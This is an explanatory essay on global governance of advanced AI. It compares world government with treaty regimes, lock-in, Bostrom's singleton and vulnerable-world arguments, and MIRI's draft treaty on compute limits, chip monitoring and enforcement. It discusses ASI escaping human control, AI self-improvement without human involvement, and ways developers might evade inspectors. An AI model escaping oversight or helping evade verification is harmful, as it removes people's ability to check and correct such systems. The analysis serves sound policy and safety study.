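# Governing advanced AI worldwide: a world government or treaties between states

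## World government, treaties and the two dangers they trade against each other

The global governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the rules that states might adopt for the most capable AI systems, and who would have the power to make every state follow them. Debate centres on two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as humans across all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially better than humans at all of them. Some participants want the world to halt before ASI, while others want to slow or steer development. They all face the same difficulty, which is that if one company or state stops, the others can continue.

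In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave this difficulty as its reason for withdrawing a safety promise. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training any model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now described a collective action problem, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and the result is bad for everyone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. It also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, as did Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had voiced similar concerns.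 The episode is better evidence of how leading companies behave under competition than of whether a pause by one of them would make the world less safe.

Governments view one another in much the same way. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, US and Chinese companies lead the field, and the White House is wary of any measure that could help Asian rivals gain on American firms.

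A rule that ends the race to build advanced AI has to bind every state able to build it, and an institution that can bind the United States and China can probably bind anyone. Such an institution may turn into a tyranny that nobody can remove. An arrangement too weak to bind all these states would let the race continue, possibly until someone builds a system that nobody can control. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, although people disagree about how much, and about how far good institutional design could lessen the trade-off.

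### Why AI might need worldwide control

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the warning is right, a single careless developer could cause a disaster that spreads to other countries.

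The pace of development adds urgency. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this a tipping point, beyond which people might not fully understand the changes or be able to guarantee control over them.

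Even if ASI causes no accidents and obeys its builders perfectly, whoever builds it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and resources large enough to dominate the world. Every other country therefore has a stake in who builds it and on what terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a more general argument, the vulnerable world hypothesis, that some technologies destroy civilization by default unless the world takes extraordinary measures.

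Many officials now accept at least the premise that the problem is global. Nine heads of state and government and nine companies, OpenAI and Microsoft among them, signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. They called the risks "inherently global" and agreed that no state, company or international organization could manage all of them alone. In September a larger group of leaders had issued President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. (Verification is the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.)

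None of these texts demands a halt, and an institution that can convene states cannot necessarily compel them. The United States and China were both missing from the September call (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026), and neither signed in Paris. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". So a fair number of governments agree that the problem is worldwide, but the two that matter most have not joined them, and hardly anyone in office has endorsed worldwide enforcement.

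### A scale of arrangements

The options differ in how much authority states give up. The table shows who makes the rules under each option, who controls the force used to enforce them, and who can leave.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Who holds the force | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate national policies | Each state, for itself | Each state | Nobody needs to, since no state has joined anything |
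| Treaty | States jointly, by consent | Each state | Any member, on the treaty's terms |
| Treaty with an inspectorate | States jointly, sometimes through a council | Each state; the inspectors only check and report | Any member, though inspectors may expose secret breaches before it goes |
| Joint project | A board on which member states vote | Each state keeps its army, but the project holds the most capable AI | Members, on agreed terms and probably at the price of access to the AI |
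| World government | One authority, for all states and people | The same authority | Nobody, unless its constitution allows it |

Both treaty rows are forms of what this debate calls a treaty regime, in which states agree to rules, sometimes with inspectors and councils to administer them, and keep their own armed forces. The idea is old. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century theorist of the all-powerful state, thought leagues between countries "profitable for the time they last". Immanuel Kant wanted a voluntary federation of free states that would secure each one's freedom without acquiring the powers of a state itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces this history and describes a plan that fits the scale badly. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form an irrevocable alliance with a permanent congress to judge their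 disputes. If one of them defied the congress, the others would attack it together. The princes would have kept their armies, as under a treaty, but none could have left, as under a world government. Whether states keep their armies is a separate question from whether they can leave, and a strong AI treaty could also let them keep their armies while forbidding them to leave.

Some proposals are looser than any treaty. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter favours networks in which regulators and judges from different countries cooperate without coercion. These networks belong between the first two rows. Thomas Weiss, a scholar of international organization, called the existing voluntary bodies and networks "so obviously inadequate" to global problems that the world might need institutions above states.

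World government means one political authority that makes and enforces law over all states and people. The international lawyer Richard Falk, who opposes it, listed its minimum features as compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with the means of enforcement, and some centralized leadership. Disarmament distinguishes world government from all the other arrangements. Albert Einstein, who favoured world government, also insisted on disarmament. The world government he proposed in 1946 would have had "the sole disposition of offensive weapons". By this standard the United Nations is a treaty regime, even though people sometimes describe it as a limited world government.

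A joint project, in which several states own and govern one AI development programme, is the least stable entry in the table because it could become a world government in practice without anyone founding one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this could happen. The project's board would decide what its AGI obeys, and if AGI then led quickly to ASI, the board would control something that no outside government could match. To prepare for this, the note suggests giving member countries fixed, weighted votes and setting interim terms that they must renegotiate after a set number of years, as members of the satellite consortium Intelsat once did. How likely this outcome is depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated AI progress turns out to be, which nobody knows. Outside countries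 could also interrupt the process by threatening war or withholding chipmaking components.

### Singletons

Much of the literature uses the term "singleton", which is wider than "world government". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

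A democratic world republic could fit Bostrom's definition of a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, perhaps one that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise stays almost invisible in daily life. Bostrom's "agency" could even be a moral code rather than an organization. Suppose that a code requires its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow it and monitoring is good enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code spreads until it is universal. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's actions, it counts as a singleton, even without a capital, president or army of its own.

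This makes treaties and central control less distinct than they look. A treaty whose members traded AI chips only with each other might work like Bostrom's code, and if states became unable to escape it, it would arguably be a singleton. A world government so weak that a large province could overthrow it would not be a singleton by Bostrom's test, because it could not protect its own supremacy.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The drawback is that the whole world depends on one authority. When a state goes bad today, rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign ideas and examples can inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether the benefit outweighs the risk, and he allows that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

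### Three kinds of lock-in

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time, whether or not anyone chose it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill adopts a more technical definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards. MacAskill points out that "hard to change" has to include cases where the people in power could change course but never will. He also acknowledges that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary historical influence.

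People on opposite sides of the AI debate both warn of lock-in, often without noticing that they mean different things.

One meaning of lock-in is competition that nobody can stop, even if nobody wanted it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), drawing on the political scientist Paul Pierson, explains that this sort of lock-in often arises from coordination effects, sunk costs and organizational routines. Companies that have built data centres and governments that have built military plans around AI find it hard to turn back, and each can point to the others as a reason to continue. A race to ASI cannot itself last for a very long time, because somebody wins it, everybody stops, or it ends in catastrophe, but its outcome could last. Rivalry between states armed with advanced AI, however, might go on indefinitely.

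Critics of world government usually have in mind a ruler whom nobody can remove. The ruler could be a person, a party, a committee or an AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time, because no other states would compete with it and because AI could help to entrench it. (How AI might do so is a subject of its own, which a later section takes up.)

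Finally, even without a tyrant, states could become bound by a rule that nobody can repeal, such as a permanent ban on ASI. The ban might be wise when states adopt it but harmful a century later, if researchers have learned to build ASI safely by then. Forethought describes how two countries could bind themselves indefinitely by aligning all their military and police AIs with a treaty, provided that each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. This is possible in principle but not yet in practice, because it would require advances in understanding what goes on inside AI models.

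It is important to distinguish these because fixing one can cause another. A ban ends the competition, but a ban with no way to end it is itself a locked-in rule, and the agency that enforces it could produce a ruler nobody can remove. The objection that a world authority risks lock-in and the reply that the AI race is already locked in may both be right.

### Concentrated power

Power is concentrated when so few people control decisive force or resources that nobody else can check them. A world government would not necessarily concentrate power, since elections and courts might restrain its officials. The fear is that a person, faction or state could capture the government and use it for its own ends.

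Concentrated power can exist without lock-in. MacAskill's example is a world dictator who later chooses to give up power, so that many different futures remain open. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. Lock-in can also happen when power is spread out. If technology made defence much easier than attack, and it stayed that way, many independent states could each hold their territory forever, with none dominating the others.

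In practice, the two probably occur together more often than these examples suggest. A dictator could in theory resign, but may well want to stay and faces little pressure to hear opposing arguments. For these reasons, Forethought treats a global dictatorship as a serious lock-in risk.

### The four positions

Supporters of a world authority think that only a body able to coerce every state can reliably stop dangerous AI development, and they accept some risk of tyranny in return. Supporters of treaties think that states can halt AI development or control its pace through verified agreements, and they want states to stay armed and independent as a safeguard against any single ruler. A third group wants several governments to build the most advanced AI together, so that they stop racing each other and no country controls it alone. Opponents of any central authority think it would be more dangerous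 than the AI development it was meant to stop, and they would rely on national laws, competition and a balance of power among many developers and states.

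## The case for a single world authority

In the years just after Hiroshima, some scientists and philosophers concluded that only a world government could safely hold the atomic bomb. People who want a world authority over superintelligence rely on much of the same reasoning.

### Einstein and Russell after Hiroshima

In a 1945 *Atlantic Monthly* interview, Einstein argued that war was certain as long as sovereign nations held great power, and that the atomic bomb had only made it more destructive. (Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, has a reprint. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, Raymond Swing ghost-wrote the piece.) Einstein wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to hand all their military strength to a world government. One negotiator from each country would settle the constitution, and the Soviet Union would write the first draft, which he hoped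 would reduce its distrust. Smaller countries could then join or stay out. He opposed a gradual approach because a country that kept the bomb secret while it moved slowly would frighten the others into arming.

Einstein did not think treaties could work. Global Governance Forum's *Albert Einstein* quotes him as writing that nations would give only "lip service" to treaties as long as they considered atomic energy and armaments vital to their security. A government whose survival depends on a rival's promise will prepare for the rival to break that promise, and those preparations give the rival a reason to break it.

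Einstein (1947) described the institution in more detail in *Atomic War or Peace*. Countries would pool their armed forces and keep only local police. The authority would mix the units and station them away from home, as Austria-Hungary had done with its regiments. Voters in each country would elect delegates by secret ballot, so that they represented people instead of governments. Einstein was willing to begin without the Soviet Union, though he saw "great peril" in this, and he wanted Soviet observers at every session in the meantime. He also criticized the American terms for the Baruch Plan, the 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He objected that the United States would not renounce first use of the bomb until other countries accepted those terms.

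No member could secede from Einstein's proposed world government, and he admitted that this might lead to civil war. "Do I fear tyranny of a World Government? Of course I do," he said in 1945, but he feared another war more. He also expected a world government to come eventually. If states did not create one by agreement, he thought, the winner of a world war would impose one and maintain it by force.

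Four Soviet scientists, including Vavilov and Frumkin, objected to world government in an open letter of 1947. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein had helped to found, printed it with his reply as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (1948). The four argued that a world government would serve the big capitalist powers and would ask peoples who had only just won independence to give it up. Einstein replied that they condemned anarchy in economic life but defended it between states. He granted that any government can decay into tyranny, and thought the danger greater where the government also controls education, information and everyone's livelihood. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a world government's powers narrow, but a much weaker answer to the charge that the United States would dominate it. A country that trails in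 AI today could make the same charge against an authority designed in Washington.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was more willing to use threats. In "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War" (1946), he called for an international government with a monopoly on atomic bombs, air forces and uranium, and with inspectors who could enter any factory unannounced. If the Soviet Union refused to join, he favoured pressure even at the risk of war. Perkins (1994) calls this a conditional advocacy of preventive war, since Russell's threat depended on how the Soviets behaved. When Einstein suggested changes to one of his articles in November 1947, Russell replied that it was "useless to make any attempt whatever to conciliate Russia". In letters from 1948, Einstein still hoped that the Soviets would join out of self-interest (History News Network, *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the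 USSR up for auction*).

Neither Einstein nor Russell had a good answer to a great power that refuses to join. Einstein would have left it outside, but then the new authority has no monopoly of force and the arms race may go on. Russell would have threatened it, which may start the war that the authority was meant to prevent.

Einstein's prediction of certain war has not come true. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, nobody founded a world government, and the great powers have not fought a nuclear war since. This counts against him, though how much depends on how lucky the world has been. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), mentions one estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding one. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between a third and a half. The political scientists Kenneth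 Waltz and John Mueller, however, think the probability was very low throughout.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper extends the argument from the bomb to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and could not put one back if it did. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and some people would have used it.

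The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

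The default condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone abhors. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many act in their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

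He then sorts the ways in which a technology could be fatal under these conditions.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain strong reasons to cause or risk devastation | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
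| 2b | Very many actors each profit from doing a little damage | Global warming several times as severe as the real one | Global governance, with more policing if violations are hard to see |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution, if everyone with the technology shares it |

In a note, Bostrom suggests that a race to superintelligence could be a real case of type 2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone less careful, a dilemma close to the one Anthropic described in 2026. A type 2a danger comes from a few powerful actors, and controlling them need not involve watching everybody. If small groups could one day build ASI cheaply, the danger would look more like type 1, and the case for mass surveillance would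 become much stronger.

Bostrom considers four solutions, one of which is to stop technological development. He thinks stopping all of it would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he considers it sensible to avoid particularly dangerous lines of research. His framework is therefore compatible with a ban on ASI alone.

Another option is to change people's motives. If a new weapon let an ordinary person kill at least a million people, nobody would know in advance whether the true figure was a million, ten million, a billion or everyone. The number of malicious people needed to devastate civilization would therefore also be unknown. If that number is equally likely to lie anywhere across about four orders of magnitude, halving the malicious population is a shift of only 0.3 orders, so it would change the outcome in roughly 7 or 8% of cases. Bostrom estimates that it would reduce the risk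 by 5 or 10%.

This leaves preventive policing and global governance, and Bostrom argues that a general solution requires both. A state with perfect control over its citizens could still launch a first strike, and peace between governments would not stop one person from releasing a pathogen. The two also depend on each other, because a single state that declines to monitor its people, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, leaves all the others exposed. Bostrom says effective global governance could compel such a state to act, and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

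To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and sound. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines watch the officers for abuse. He calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. The total would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not a cost estimate, and he uses it to show when the system would become affordable.

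Bostrom does not recommend building this system, and he says he chose its Orwellian name deliberately. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. In his view, the hypothesis gives people one reason to favour stronger policing and stronger global governance, in proportion to how probable it is. Other considerations could outweigh this reason, and he lists several, including the danger that a captured world government might never allow experiments that could reveal a better system. He says almost nothing about how much these considerations matter, and declines to judge the overall balance.

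He argues that a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, while surveillance systems and international institutions take years to build, so a world that waits for a clear warning may act too late. He therefore considers building the capacity early and keeping it mostly unused. He concedes that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He would start with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology.

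People on both sides often assume the paper supports more than it does. It supports a world government for AI only if one also accepts that ASI is a black ball, that weaker institutions would fail to stop it, and that the risk of tyranny is smaller than the risk from ASI. The hypothesis also does not favour a democratic authority over other kinds. Bostrom notes that, under the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

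### Wendt's prediction and Tännsjö's democracy

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) that history tends towards a worldwide monopoly on legitimate organized violence. He thought it is pushed that way by insecurity between states, which makes weapons and wars more and more destructive, and by the struggle of individuals and groups to be recognized as equals. In his account, the states system passes through a society of states, a world society and collective security before it becomes a world state, because each earlier stage leaves somebody exposed to violence or without full recognition. Wendt guessed that this would take a century or two. His world state would not need a single leader or an army of its own, since national forces could act under its command.

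Wendt's argument depends on the premise that no arrangement short of a world state can remain stable, which is hard to establish from a few centuries of evidence. It also depends on people who lack recognition being able to disrupt the order that denies it to them. This is why he expects an empire built by conquest to fail, but a ruler with AI police might keep such an empire going. Even if Wendt is right that a world state is inevitable, it might not be desirable, and his timescale is too long to help anyone who wants to stop ASI within a few years.

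In *Global Democracy* (2008), the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that only a world government can secure peace, global justice and a habitable environment, and that a parliament elected by the whole world's population should control it. He rejects sharing sovereignty between states and a global body, because one or the other must have final authority in a serious conflict.

Tännsjö's argument makes the demanding assumption that a world electorate would accept losing a vote, as citizens of a country usually do. With one vote per person, India and China would together have about 35% of the votes and the United States about 4%, and it is hard to imagine Americans surrendering their army on those terms. Tännsjö later became less optimistic, arguing in *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023) that a world government might have to start as a despotism and become democratic later. This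 removes much of the reassurance that democracy was supposed to provide, because the despots would have to agree to give up power.

### An authority limited to war and catastrophic technology

All these arguments start from problems that states fail to solve separately, but this does not mean that one government must enforce everything. Some global agreements work without a central enforcer. Bostrom himself cites the Montreal Protocol, which successfully addressed ozone depletion. States can also enforce rules on one another through sanctions or joint military action. These methods become unreliable when the violator is nearly as strong as everyone else combined, or when it could win before the others react. People who fear a race to ASI expect both conditions to hold, so the case for a superior force is strongest for ASI and much weaker for fisheries or tax evasion.

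An agency that can overrule a great power needs stronger forces than that power. If each danger had its own such agency, two of them could end up fighting each other. This is a good argument for putting decisive force under one command, though not for letting that command run schools or set taxes. Agencies that only inspect could still be separate.

In his 1947 essay, Einstein proposed a narrower authority, restricted "altogether to the field of security". Common Dreams describes a similar plan by Emery Reves, whose 1945 book *The Anatomy of Peace* Einstein recommended. Reves wanted a world federation to handle only what nations could not, and to make laws that bind individuals instead of governments. Binding individuals could be especially useful for AI, because a court could have the head of a company arrested for training a forbidden model, so the authority would not have to bomb or impoverish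 the whole country. A modern version of this authority would control all major military forces and prohibit or license a short list of technologies, including ASI. Countries would keep their police, taxes and most of their laws. The authority would still be a world government, because its members would have given up their armies.

A world authority's powers would be hard to keep narrow. Einstein himself changed the limits he proposed. In 1945 he wanted the authority to intervene wherever a minority oppressed a majority, and named Argentina and Spain. In 1947 he thought experience might show that it needed some economic powers too. AI would make the limits harder to maintain because it has uses in almost every industry, so an official responsible for preventing ASI could plausibly claim an interest in chip factories, data centres and university research.

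A world authority with only a few purposes can also need extensive powers. To abolish nuclear weapons, Bostrom would allow inspections with "whatever level of intrusiveness" it takes to guarantee that nobody rebuilds them. Applying the same standard to ASI might require opening every large computer in the world to inspectors, at least until someone finds a less intrusive method that works.

Above all, a force that can defeat any member state can probably also ignore its own charter. Kant feared this despotism, and the investor Peter Thiel fears it now. Einstein's mixed regiments and elected delegates were partial protections, since a commander trying to seize power would need soldiers from many countries to obey. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance to work only with the permission of several independent parties. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to this, but leaves open how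 likely anyone is to achieve it.

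## The case for treaties that halt or pace AI development

Einstein did not trust treaties to control the atomic bomb, but supporters of an AI treaty give two reasons why AI may be different. First, an ASI that nobody can control would threaten the country that built it as much as any other, so a country that broke the treaty by building one would gain nothing. Second, training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which a rival that suspected cheating could hope to find.

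A government convinced that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would kill its own people has no motive to build it in secret, but one that expects to control ASI and gain a decisive strategic advantage has a very strong motive. Since governments cannot be sure what their rivals believe, a treaty has to rely mainly on verification.

### Campaigns for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon,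 and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025). In the institute's own polling, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, inferred that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the poll doesn't show this, because someone can dislike unregulated development and still want their own country to win.

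The campaign group ControlAI also wants a ban. Its head, Andrea Miotti, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

An article in the online magazine Persuasion argued in June 2026 that states could monitor and enforce a ban, because advanced AI, like nuclear weapons, depends on a large and traceable industrial process. One reader replied that finding the right learning algorithm might take far less computing power than today's data centres have, and that outsiders could not tell what the scientists were doing. Another pointed out that someone would have to decide what counts as superintelligence and who had broken the rules, so the ban might recreate the ultimate authority it was meant to prevent. Both objections are hard to answer without a detailed proposal.

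### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal so far, with fifteen draft treaty articles and commentary. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. They want a halt that begins before anyone builds AGI able to automate AI research and that could last for decades.

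They also explain why a halt has to be worldwide. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its initial members would be only the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could act. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would run the inspections and set the technical rules, and either country could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the head could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement, recommend amendments and perhaps win a council seat. Amendments would take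 effect once the council's members agreed on them.

Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and would keep decisions fast. But most of the world would live under rules made by two governments, which invites much the same objection that the Soviet scientists made to Einstein's plan.

The central rule is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The draft has several:

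| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| New model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

In the middle band, a developer would have to report the run in advance and show inspectors its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would each have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques from an approved list. The Technical Body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

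These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the limit low because they don't know where the danger begins. Leading models may also be closer to the limit than people assume. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less.

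### Finding and monitoring the chips

To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

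The number 16 follows from the training limits. In efficient training, one H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The table gives the authors' figures for groups of other sizes and the date by which they think inspectors could register them.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
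|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A very large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in an afternoon, so occasional visits would be useless. Such sites are also the easiest to find. A single H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so satellites can detect a large site's substations and waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which need similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre.

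Small groups of chips are harder to find, so inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and interviews with technicians. Article V of the draft gives states 120 days to move all covered chips into declared facilities, which is hard to reconcile with the two years that the authors' appendix allows for the smallest groups. Smuggling also makes the records incomplete. The authors estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000, gathered in one place, would match the largest site in the table.

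New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement. Taiwan's disputed status might prevent it from signing, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects Taiwanese nuclear sites.

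Inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so restricting a data centre to slow cables could let it run models but not train large ones. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the work that an operator declared. If these measures failed to reassure them, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Mechanisms inside the chips might eventually allow reliable remote monitoring, but by one estimate they need another two to five years of development.

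In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much AI research themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption in their draft is weaker now. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that his company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). That rule would have little point if the models couldn't help. A treaty signed now might therefore have to police what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. This makes their draft less adequate than it was, but it also supports their argument against delay.

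### Restricting research

Limits on computing power alone are not enough. Better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed threshold would allow increasingly capable models. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

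The draft therefore restricts research that could lead to ASI or help developers evade inspectors. The restrictions cover research on better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, publish, teach or host research in the prohibited category. Applied research, such as work on medical diagnosis, would stay legal unless it advanced AI's general abilities.

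Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under the treaty they propose, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

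The treaty partly answers the *Persuasion* reader who worried about algorithms, because it would forbid the search for them, but it wouldn't make that search visible. The proposal acknowledges that a small group working on an alternative approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Verification is therefore much more convincing for large training runs than for ideas, and the treaty would work best if progress continued to depend on huge numbers of chips.

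### Enforcement and withdrawal

A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. The council could then order an inspection of the suspected site, with access within 24 hours. It could order up to 20 inspections a year in each country. However, the council would need consensus to order one, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory.

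The draft has two ways around the veto. Both countries would run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the Technical Body learned. More importantly, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build ASI could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" without asking the council. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the hardware. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it would have to announce what it was attacking and when it would stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards, although a council member that had abused this power could presumably block a finding against itself.

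Scher and colleagues made these threats explicit because they think clear consequences deter better. The threat is credible against a small country, but between the United States and China it would mean one nuclear power threatening to attack the other's data centres. A later section discusses how much force a worldwide halt would require.

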